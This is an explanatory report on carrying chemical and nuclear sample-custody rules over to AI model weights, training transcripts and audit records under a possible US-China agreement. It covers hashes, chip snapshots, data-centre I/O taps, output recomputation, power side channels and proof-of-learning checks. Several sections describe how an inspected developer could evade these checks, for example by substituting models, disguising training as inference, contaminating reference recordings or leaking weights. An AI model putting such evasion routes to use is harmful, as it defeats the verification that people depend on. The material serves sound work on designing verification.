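# Applying physical sample custody rules to model weights, training logs and AI audit records

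## What do custody rules for physical samples protect against, and which AI records would need them?

Sample custody rules govern how inspectors take a physical sample, divide it, record each handover and send it for analysis, so that both sides to an agreement can rely on the result. Two international bodies have long experience with such rules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Both must expect an inspected government to dispute an unwelcome finding, and the rules exist so that the dispute does not have to rest on each side's unsupported claims.

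Researchers are discussing agreements that would limit AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. A dispute under such an agreement would depend on computer files, such as model weights, training logs and test records. No AI agreement with custody rules for these files is known to exist. The available sources are proposals, some prototypes, and the experience of auditors and courts with digital evidence, and they do not all deserve the same weight.

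Every such scheme has two roles. The inspected party, which technical papers call the Prover, is the state or developer whose conduct is in question. The Verifier is the state, inspectorate or auditor that checks that conduct.

### A chemical sample on its way from the plant to the report

The rules for chemical samples are in Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, mostly in paragraphs 52 to 58. An undated fact sheet from the OPCW laboratory in Rijswijk, with data up to July 2014, gives more practical detail. Suppose inspectors visit a chemical plant to check its products against its declaration and want a sample from one reactor.

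The inspectors choose the reactor (paragraph 45), but a representative of the plant or the government draws the liquid while the inspectors watch (paragraph 52). The inspectors may draw it themselves only if the other side agreed in advance. The samples are small, usually 5 millilitres for an ordinary organic liquid, 2.5 millilitres for a suspected warfare agent and 250 grams for soil.

The team then splits the sample into eight portions. It gives one to the inspected state as a reference sample, uses two for on-site analysis, and keeps five in case off-site laboratories have to examine them. Part II doesn't set the number of portions; eight is OPCW practice. Paragraph 54 gives the inspected state the right to keep portions of every sample or to take duplicates, and paragraph 57 requires at least two laboratories for any off-site analysis. If two laboratories use one portion each, three remain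 for a repeat.

The analysis takes place on site where possible (paragraph 53). The inspectors bring their own instrument, a gas chromatograph coupled to a mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture into its components and records the masses of each. They compare the readings with an OPCW database of about 5,000 compounds. State representatives may be present throughout. They may examine the instrument when it enters the country and exclude it if it lacks the documents and devices that authenticate it (paragraph 29). The inspectorate must protect the equipment against unauthorised alteration (paragraph 28).

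If the on-site work does not settle the matter, some of the five reserved portions go to off-site laboratories. According to the fact sheet, the team leader recommends this to the Director-General, the head of the OPCW; under paragraph 55, the inspection team judges whether a transfer is necessary. The Director-General selects the laboratories from a certified list and is responsible for the security and confidentiality of the samples (paragraph 56). The samples are inviolable while inspectors carry them, subject to the Convention's other provisions (paragraph 11(d)). The laboratories return any unused material.

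Before the team leaves, it gives the state its preliminary findings and a list of all samples and documents it is taking away. The team leader signs, and the state's representative countersigns to show that he has taken notice of the contents (paragraph 60). The countersignature makes it hard to claim later that a listed vial never left the plant, but it does not concede anything about the findings. The final report contains the laboratories' results and describes their equipment and methods (paragraph 58).

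These rules have been used less in hostile conditions than their wording might suggest. The Convention allows challenge inspections, in which one state accuses another and inspectors test the accusation, but by the time of the fact sheet the OPCW had carried these out only in exercises. Its analysts had worked on 8 to 10 inspection missions a year and on the investigation of alleged chemical attacks in Syria.

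*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists environmental sampling among the IAEA's methods, alongside material accountancy, on-site inspection, remote surveillance and satellite imagery. In swipe sampling, inspectors wipe cotton cloths over walls, floors and equipment, and laboratories search the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium, whose isotopes show how the material was enriched or irradiated. Inspectors take several swipes so that the agency can keep some in reserve. The agency removes the names of the country and the plant and sends the swipes to its network of laboratories under code numbers. In 2003, swipes from the Iranian enrichment site at Natanz carried particles of highly enriched uranium. The laboratories had identified the particles correctly, but their origin was disputed, and Iran said they had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. Two years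 later, after a comparison with parts from Pakistan, the agency judged that the evidence tended to support Iran's account for most of the particles.

### The faults the rules guard against

The portion left with the inspected state guards against substitution. If the laboratories report a banned chemical, the state can test its own portion, and a third party can compare it with those the OPCW still holds. All the portions came from the same liquid, so they should match. If they do not, somebody has swapped or spoiled one of them, though the comparison alone does not show who.

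To find out who tampered with a sample, investigators need the custody record, which lists who held each portion, when, and what they did with it. The record guards against tampering because it narrows down when it could have happened and who could have done it. A vial that left the plant on Monday and reached the laboratory on Thursday, with nothing entered for Wednesday, is open to challenge even if nobody touched it. Investigators can also use the record to find mistakes, such as two vials put in the wrong boxes.

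Laboratories make mistakes too. The OPCW fact sheet lists false positives and impurities from the manufacturing process first among its difficulties, because wrongly reporting a banned chemical has diplomatic consequences. Two independent laboratories are unlikely to make the same random error, but they may well share a bias if both know that the sample comes from a state they distrust. Blind analysis addresses this by withholding information that could sway the analysts, and the IAEA's code numbers are a simple way to do it. Paragraphs 52 to 58 of the Annex require a second laboratory but contain no rule on blind analysis.

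On-territory analysis protects the inspected state's secrets. A few millilitres from a reactor can reveal a commercial process as well as a violation, but a sample that never leaves the plant cannot reveal much abroad. Some companies also require the instrument to run in a "restricted" mode, in which analysts may not compare their readings with the general reference libraries. This protects the company's secrets but weakens the finding somewhat. The fact sheet lists it as a limitation of the method because the analysts may be unable to characterise the sample fully.

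All of these practices start only once the liquid is in the vial, so none of them shows that it came from the reactor. That link between a sample and its origin is called provenance. Chemical inspectors establish it largely by pointing at the reactor and watching somebody open the valve, but they can't watch a file's origin in a comparable way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a human inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. AI evidence therefore needs a technical way to establish provenance before the other protections are worth much.

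### The records that would serve as evidence

The Chemical Weapons Convention has lighter rules for records than for samples. Inspectors may examine documents they consider relevant (paragraph 47). The team and the inspected state each keep a copy of every photograph (paragraph 48), and the state may have copies of the data gathered about its plant (paragraph 50). These lighter rules are enough because the records support a finding that rests mainly on chemical analysis. Under an AI agreement, records would be the main evidence, and the inspected party would have written most of them.

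The principal kinds answer different questions.

| Record | What it contains | What it could help to settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, fixed by training, that make a model behave as it does | What the model can do; whether it is the model that the developer declared | How much computing went into it |
| Checkpoint | A copy of the weights saved at one point during training | Whether training passed through the stages that the developer describes, or went on after an agreed stop | What happened between one checkpoint and the next |
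| Training transcript | Code, order of the data, settings and checkpoints that together claim to explain the training | Whether a run exceeded a compute limit or used prohibited data | Whether the developer carried out another run and did not declare it |
| Audit records | Test questions, model outputs, scores, tool logs and reports from an evaluation or investigation | Whether a test showed a dangerous ability, and whether the developer knew before release | Whether the model in the test is the model in use |

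The weights alone may not be enough to show whether a training run stayed within a compute limit. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a standard language model as C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) processed during training. Under a hypothetical treaty limit of 10²⁵ operations, a model with 100 billion weights could be trained on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed the limit. Both runs would produce a file of the same size and layout. An inspector can count N in the file, but D is recorded only in the training transcript, so the finding depends on whether the transcript is accurate.

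A reference copy of a model's weights also differs from a reference portion of a solvent, which gives the recipient only a few millilitres. The copy contains the whole model, and whoever holds it can run it.

Audit records raise a different problem because the Verifier or an outside evaluator often creates them. The inspected party then has as much reason as anyone to fear an altered score or a missing log, and would want its own copy from the first day. A score also means little without a record of the exact questions, the tools the model could use, the settings, and the number of attempts it had. If the evaluator keeps only the final report, nobody can later repeat the test.

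### Hashes, commitments, enclaves and attestation

A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of a model's weights produces a hash with no recognizable resemblance to the original. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to reconstruct a large unknown file from its hash. Comparing hashes therefore shows in moments whether two copies of a file match in every bit, whereas two portions of soil never match perfectly and chemists have to argue about how close is close enough.

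A commitment is a hash that somebody deposits in advance. If a developer deposits the hash of a training transcript with an inspectorate in March and a dispute arises in September, the developer can show the transcript and the inspectorate can recompute the hash. A match shows that the transcript is the file hashed in March. The inspectorate learns nothing about the contents until the developer shows the transcript. Short files need an extra precaution. If a test result can only read "pass" or "fail", an outsider can hash both words and see which hash matches, so the depositor adds a long random number to the file before hashing it and reveals the number together with the file.

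A commitment to a file is not evidence that the file's contents are true, just as a very good seal on a sample jar is not evidence of what went into the jar. If a developer invents a transcript in February and deposits its hash in March, it has bound itself to an invented transcript.

An enclave is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter its contents. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, about which software it is running. Together they could assure each side that a computation uses the agreed software, much as the authentication documents in paragraph 29 assure each side that the inspectors' gas chromatograph is the agreed instrument. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, this approach, called confidential computing, already works at a limited scale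 for low-sensitivity material on recent chips such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell series. The Initiative expects that extremely sensitive computations will first require serious investment in data-centre security and verification equipment. Frontier model weights would presumably count as sensitive material.

Policy papers have discussed these tools in general terms. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audit trails that are difficult to falsify and hardware that attests to what developers do, and it says developers' own reports cannot replace outside verification. In China, Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay on the website of a Tsinghua University research centre, describes tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Dong adds that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing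 anything about the weights or data. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, explains that one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result, with assurance that the right program ran on the right data. Cryptography can tie the computation to a particular committed file, but someone must still establish that the file came from the training run in dispute.

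### How far the analogy has been worked out

AI is often compared to arms control, but less often in detail. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) complains that people often dismiss the idea of an "IAEA for AI" at the level of whole organisations. She instead examines 24 of the agency's tools one by one, asking whether each could have an AI counterpart and how feasible that counterpart would be in terms of technology, institutions, politics and timing.

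The body of Krawec's paper discusses three examples, none of which is sampling. She rates a public database of open-source information on AI development as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible, since it depends on their goodwill. An inventory of the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that states submit, ranks low because it requires a central body with the power to demand it. Krawec refers readers to an Appendix A for the complete mapping, but the ten pages in the conference proceedings do not include it. Her choice of examples is understandable, because she was looking for steps that somebody could take soon, and she notes that many IAEA tools depend on measurements of nuclear material, which AI does not have.

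She does observe, however, that the IAEA draws on three streams of information (what states report, what inspectors collect, and what open sources and other states supply) and checks each against the others. Its conclusions therefore rarely depend on a swipe sample alone. A Verifier with no other information about a data centre might have to depend on a training transcript alone, and the transcript would then need stricter handling rules.

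Other papers are less concerned with handling evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) draws lessons from the OPCW and the IAEA, including the need for technical expertise and the use of shared benefits to attract members, and lists developing robust verification methods as future work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that each analogy with an existing inspection regime has significant limitations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement and what happens after someone detects a violation. Custody rules matter most after detection, when the accused state denies the finding and asks to see the evidence.

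*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, is the most direct treatment of the two leading AI powers. Written by twelve Chinese and Western authors, it examines how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. It discusses three complementary approaches: verification through oversight, through proof and through infrastructure. It describes the mechanisms as uneven in maturity and calls for more research and testing, with public authorities and industry involved. Checkable claims matter for custody because they identify what an inspector should sample. A claim that "this run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations" points to a particular transcript and particular weights, which a claim that "the developer trained responsibly" does not.

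### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

Official talks between the US and China have not reached the point where sampling rules would come up, at least in public, but unofficial talks began earlier. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes a busy round of "Track Two" meetings, in which experts and former officials from both countries talk privately. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in some of them, credits years of such meetings with preparing the two countries' 2024 understanding that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

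The United States and China held talks on AI in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious AI incidents and said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* also lists model testing among the subjects. Exchanging practices falls far short of mutual inspection, but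 a warning channel could still produce the first dispute over AI evidence if one side traced an incident to a model in the other country and the other side asked for the logs.

President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, saying that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. TechRadar's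 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise is currently hard to verify because the two sides have yet to define a major military action or how much human participation would satisfy them.

Commercial rivalry continues alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and China objected. The American think tank IFP has recommended that the US use the dialogue to prepare verification measures jointly with China. The two presidents are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also have to address the future of their tariff truce.

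## How can an inspector know that a file is the model that was trained or used?

An IAEA inspector knows where the dust in a swipe sample came from because she collected it herself. But an inspector usually gets a weights file from the party under suspicion. Nothing in the file identifies the machines that produced it, and a developer could hand over a weaker model than the one in dispute.

A matching hash shows that a file's bytes have not changed since somebody first hashed them (integrity), but it does not link the file to a particular training run or to the service that people were using (provenance). A developer could deposit the hash of a harmless model and later present that model, and the hashes would match. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that uses two separate checks on AI work done on another company's computers. Hash matching confirms that nobody has altered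 the stored data. An enclave then recomputes a small part of the work, chosen by the client, to see whether the stored results follow from the stored inputs.

Both checks start from the company's own records, so an inspector who distrusts the company needs evidence from where the computing happens. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list possible sources of such evidence, including security features built into chips, taps on network cables and sensors such as power meters. They expect that a determined state could get round all of these until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially.

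### Snapshots inside the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how the chips used for training could supply this evidence. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers spread its weights over many chips, and each holds an up-to-date slice throughout training. In this plan, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the work at random moments, copies the slice to storage that the Prover controls and computes a hash of it. The firmware either keeps the hash in memory that no other software can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because a Prover who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights before each copy.

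Inspectors later pick chips at random from a register of all the Prover's chips. At the data centre or a neutral site, they check each chip's serial number, read out the hashes and look for signs of tampering. For every hash, the Prover must produce the matching slice and explain how it arose, using a training transcript that the Verifier then tests. As in a financial audit, refusing would suggest guilt.

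The plan partly replaces the watched valve at the chemical plant, because each hash comes from a numbered chip that inspectors can hold and the Prover does not choose which weights the firmware records. However, the hash shows only that the weights were in the chip's memory, so the transcript has to account for how they got there. The check is simpler for a model in service because its weights no longer change. A slice from a chip answering users' questions should match the corresponding slice of the declared file.

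The number of chips that inspectors must examine depends on how large a training run they want to catch. In each monitoring period they need at least s chips, where

s = [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)] × (M ÷ T)

q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × M))

Here p is the desired probability of catching the run, M is the length of the monitoring period in days, and T is the length of the run in days. H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number one chip performs per day, C is the number of chips the Prover owns, and f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. The fraction H ÷ (a × T × C) is the smallest share of the Prover's chips that the run could have occupied. The factor after it is the chance that a chip in the run recorded at least one snapshot during the period. Their product is q, the chance that a randomly chosen chip carries evidence.

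Shavit sets p at 90%, M at 30 days and f at 0.1, or one snapshot every ten days on average. A chip in the run then has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot. A run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations would occupy 314 Nvidia H100 chips for a year. If the Prover owns 100,000 of these chips, q is about 0.3% and inspectors must examine 771 chips a year, or about 63 every 30 days. The table gives Shavit's yearly figures for this and two other runs.

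| Training run | Prover owns 1,000 chips | Prover owns 100,000 chips | Prover owns 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³ operations) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Projected model with 280 billion weights (9.9 × 10²⁴) | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion weights (1.3 × 10²⁶) | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

The inspectors' workload grows roughly in proportion to the stock of chips and shrinks as the run gets larger, so the largest runs are the easiest to catch. For worldwide monitoring, Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated that catching runs of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 examinations a year. If one inspector can handle 1,000 chips a year, that comes to 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation,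 so the guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit. The Verifier can compensate by setting its own threshold lower.

Some of the assumptions behind these figures are hard to meet. Manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. No simple test shows whether a chip is training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate, so Shavit would exempt some chips from monitoring for now. A Prover with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections, and Shavit relies on inspectors to find the damage most such attacks leave. A chipmaker on the Prover's side could also build in a hidden way to switch the recording off. The United States and China would each have reason to worry about this if the other's companies made the chips.

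### Hashes taken at the edge of the data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a gateway device on every cable between a data centre's computers and the outside world, to avoid relying on the chips. The device hashes all data passing in either direction and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the underlying data for as long as the agreement requires.

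Later, the Verifier picks a hash and challenges the Prover to produce the data behind it. The Prover sends the matching requests and responses to a verification facility, a guarded computing site that releases only agreed results. The facility runs the declared model on the recorded requests, reconstructs the traffic and hashes it. If the new hash matches the old one, the Verifier has good reason to believe that the data centre did the declared work. The Verifier can challenge a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a share x of the records is false, the probability that k random challenges include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − x)^k. For example, if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges give the Verifier about a 96% chance of detecting the misreporting, however much traffic there was.

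The Prover may suspect that the gateway sends the Verifier more than hashes, and the Verifier may suspect that the Prover alters the hashes on their way out. Optical splitters address both worries. A passive splitter divides the light in a fibre into two identical signals and has no processor that anybody could reprogram. One splitter sits on the fibre that carries the hashes to the Verifier and gives the Prover a copy. The Prover has the original data and knows the hashing method, so it can recompute every hash and check that nothing else is on the line. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, stops the Prover from interfering with the Verifier's branch.

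The hashes also pass through a device, controlled by the Prover, that evens out their timing so the intervals between them cannot carry a message to the Verifier. A splitter behind this device lets the Verifier confirm that the hashes came through unchanged. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side controls the result. The design has no processor that both sides must trust.

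Short messages can be guessed in the same way as a "pass" or "fail" result. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could identify a plausible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing longer stretches of traffic together.

Nobody has yet tested the design in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues describe it as conceptual and in need of empirical validation, but they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Most of the components are already on sale, and stock exchanges use similar taps to timestamp trades precisely.

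Some information could still leak unnoticed even if the device worked. For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), Cankaya and colleagues estimate worst-case leakage of about 40 megabits per second. This assumes that every GPU is serving users at full capacity and that the Prover controls all the outputs. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be sent out in under three days, so taps alone would not keep a secretly trained model inside the data centre. The leakage would shrink if the verification facility could reproduce outputs exactly, but the Prover would have to log its hardware, software and settings in detail to make that possible.

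The gateway also cannot detect a secret computation whose results stay inside the building. The design assumes that data can leave only through the tapped cables, and somebody has to physically guard the site to ensure this.

### Matching the declared file to the model in service

Attestation would be the most direct way to connect a file to a running service. An enclave can hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in its signed statement, which the Verifier compares with the hash of the declared file. But the Verifier then has to trust a chip in the Prover's building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this use of enclaves as still needing research and development. It cites one assessment that enclaves cannot yet support detailed checks of AI work without someone directly inspecting the customer's code or data. Another found that GPU protections did not yet cover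 jobs spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

Alternatively, the Verifier can recompute recorded outputs from the declared weights. The recomputed outputs often don't match the recorded ones exactly, even when everybody is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and on what else the server is doing. In one experiment, a model gave 80 different answers to the same question over 1,000 runs, even with deliberate randomness switched off.

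Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a comparison that tolerates these small differences. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds some random noise before it picks the highest. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole sequence. If the Verifier has the seed, it can add the same noise. The total for token i is

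z(i) = l(i) + t × g(i)

where l is the model's own score, g is the noise and t is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. The Verifier feeds the recorded question and answer through the declared weights and works out which token should have come next at every position. The gap between the expected token's total and the recorded token's total is zero if they are the same token, and it grows as the recorded token becomes harder to explain. The Verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

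In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly when both sides used the declared settings. Karvonen and colleagues then deliberately altered the models. Their test detected a reduction in the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 4, which makes a model cheaper to run but can make it worse, within 300 tokens. It did so with an AUC above 0.999 (0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of honest and altered runs). Smaller changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For the largest model, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect the two smallest changes when the honest runs came from different types of GPU.

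These results assume a threshold that raises a false alarm on at most 1% of honest batches. A commercial customer might accept that rate, but an inspectorate that tested 1,000 honest batches could expect up to ten false alarms. It would therefore need a stricter threshold, or a repeat test on fresh data, before accusing a government. The tests also concerned numerical precision and sampling settings, whereas a treaty dispute might concern a version of the model with some undeclared extra training, for which the error rates could be quite different.

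A variant called Activation-DiFR compares compressed readings of the model's internal activity and detects the reduction to 4 bits from two tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that such readings show only that the declared model could have processed a text, because a cheating provider could produce the text by other means and then run it through the declared model. The main version checks the choice of each token, which makes this kind of cheating much harder.

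Both versions require the weights, which the Prover would probably disclose only inside a verification facility. A provider could also use the declared model only for requests that look like tests. Taps at the edge of the data centre would make this harder because the Verifier would choose what to check after hashes of all the traffic had been recorded.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) applies the same principle by requiring the provider to commit to a compact trace of the model's internal state while it is serving the user. In an earlier scheme, the checker asked for a reading of that state after the service had answered, so a provider could serve users from a cheap model and answer the checker from the advertised one. The newer scheme added at most 2.1% extra load in the reported test.

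Zero-knowledge proofs would let the Prover show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) uses one to tie each answer to a hash of the private weights, so an auditor could detect a switch to a cheaper model or a secret reduction in precision. The main obstacle has been proving time. According to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026), an earlier system, zkLLM, needs up to 15 minutes per proof for models with up to 13 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues explain that such a proof covers a single token, so a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove.

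*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for proofs that anyone can check on an ordinary processor and that cover models as companies run them in practice. The proofs would allow deviations up to a small, publicly fixed limit. Even if a proof were perfect and took little compute, the Verifier would still need snapshots or a training transcript to learn where the committed weights came from.

### Tests that use only the answers

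An accuser without access to the data centre can still send questions to a public AI service and study the replies. Telling different models apart this way is fairly easy. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that a tool called LLMmap distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight carefully chosen questions. Telling a model from a slightly altered copy of itself is harder. Model equality testing compares the service's answers with answers from the reference weights, and *From Models to Services* reports that its median detection rate was 77.4%.

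Results can also vary greatly between models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier perfectly separated a 4-bit copy of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, from the original when the model had 70 billion weights. For the version with 8 billion weights, the classifier scored 0.53, little better than guessing.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that uses at most a few hundred tokens per audit and requires neither the weights nor the model's internal scores. But the tester needs a trusted reference copy of the service, such as the one the developer runs. The test therefore suits a customer who suspects a reseller. In an arms control dispute, the developer may be the party under suspicion, and the tester would then have no reliable reference.

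*Referential Security* cites a study that concluded software-only methods are unreliable against subtle substitutions. It adds that a provider's ordinary operations can change what runs under a model's name, with no intent to deceive. An agreement would therefore do better to identify models by hash than by name, and to require a new declaration whenever the hash changes. Tests that examine only a model's answers are probably most useful for screening, because an odd result could justify a formal challenge but would be weak evidence for an accusation.

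### Do weights give off a physical signal?

Some experts doubt that inspectors will ever have much to measure. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at a US government laboratory, compare AI with missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not another Soviet missile that looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. A news article about their paper, Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, goes further and states that software "leaves nothing to weigh or count".

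The original argument, which is about behaviour, is sound. Snapshots, taps and recomputed outputs can help establish which model a developer trained or used, but they cannot show whether the model would escalate a conflict. The broader claim in the news article is only partly right. A weights file on a disk gives off no signal that distinguishes it from any other file of the same size, but a chip training or running a model draws current in a recognisable pattern.

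Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier used only the current to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work, with 97% accuracy even for models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. A classifier prepared for such evasion detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time after they added another rule.

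In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work and had it flag anything that looked different, because an inspector cannot anticipate every way of disguising prohibited work. On one H200 running a small model, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method's weak point was the reference recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chip. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a problem. The reference recording therefore needs reliable provenance too.

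Measuring the power use of a whole data centre may work too. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the most effective evasion was still undetected after a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

These measurements show what kind of work a chip is doing, which is less than the neutron detectors could establish about a missile. Inspectors who find undeclared training still need a snapshot of the weights or a recomputed output to identify the model.

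## Can a training log be checked against the weights it claims to explain?

A training log, or transcript, is the developer's account of a computation that ended weeks or months earlier, so an inspector cannot measure that computation directly, as a chemist measures the liquid in a vial. But the inspector can repeat part of it. If the developer claims that a certain batch of text turned one checkpoint into the next, the inspector can load the first checkpoint, process the same text with the same code and see whether the second checkpoint comes out. Unlike a chemical test, a re-run uses up none of the sample, so both sides and any number of third parties can repeat it.

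Repeating the whole run would be the most thorough test, but it would take as much computing as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that did this routinely would spend as much on computing for audits as all its AI developers combined. Practical proposals therefore involve repeating only a sample of the run.

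### From commitment to comparison

Jia and colleagues introduced the basic method, proof of learning, in 2021 for ownership disputes, in which a developer wants to show that it trained a model that somebody else claims. Shavit adapted it to arms control, which is harder because the party under suspicion knows the model's true history and may be willing to use a lot of computing power to fabricate a false one.

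Before training, the Prover commits to its records by depositing a hash of the code, the settings and the data in their intended order. During training, it saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and deposits a hash of each. Each checkpoint has to include the state of the optimiser (the running averages that many training methods use to calculate the next update), or nobody can resume from it properly. Because the Prover makes the first deposit before it knows what weights the run will produce, it cannot choose data to fit them. In Shavit's plan, the chips that take snapshots of the weights could also log this deposit, which would show that it came before training.

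A run with thousands of checkpoints needs a compact commitment. Software can hash the checkpoint hashes in pairs, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until a single value remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last value is its root. Changing any checkpoint changes the root, so a Prover that deposits the root has committed to every checkpoint.

The Verifier then picks random segments of the training run, each running from one checkpoint to the next. It must pick them after the commitment, because a Prover who knew the choice in advance could train those segments honestly and invent the rest. For each segment, the Prover brings the files to a verification facility, where the Verifier checks them against the deposited hashes. The facility loads the starting checkpoint and trains on the recorded data in the recorded order.

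Finally, the Verifier compares the result with the next recorded checkpoint. Choi and colleagues measure the difference as

error = ‖R − B‖ ÷ ½ (‖R − A‖ + ‖B − A‖)

where A is the starting checkpoint, B is the recorded next checkpoint and R is the result of the re-run. The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The lower half of the fraction is the average distance that the weights moved during the segment. An error of 0.02 therefore means that the re-run ended 2% of a segment's length away from the recorded checkpoint. The Verifier accepts the segment if the error is below an agreed tolerance.

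### How many segments are enough?

The sampling formula that Cankaya and colleagues use for data-centre traffic applies to transcripts too. If a share p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Share of false records (p) | Records checked (k) | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,200 | 96% |
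| 1 in 10,000 | 3,200 | 27% |

The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of false records but not on the size of the run. Raising the last figure in the table to 95% would take about 30,000 checks.

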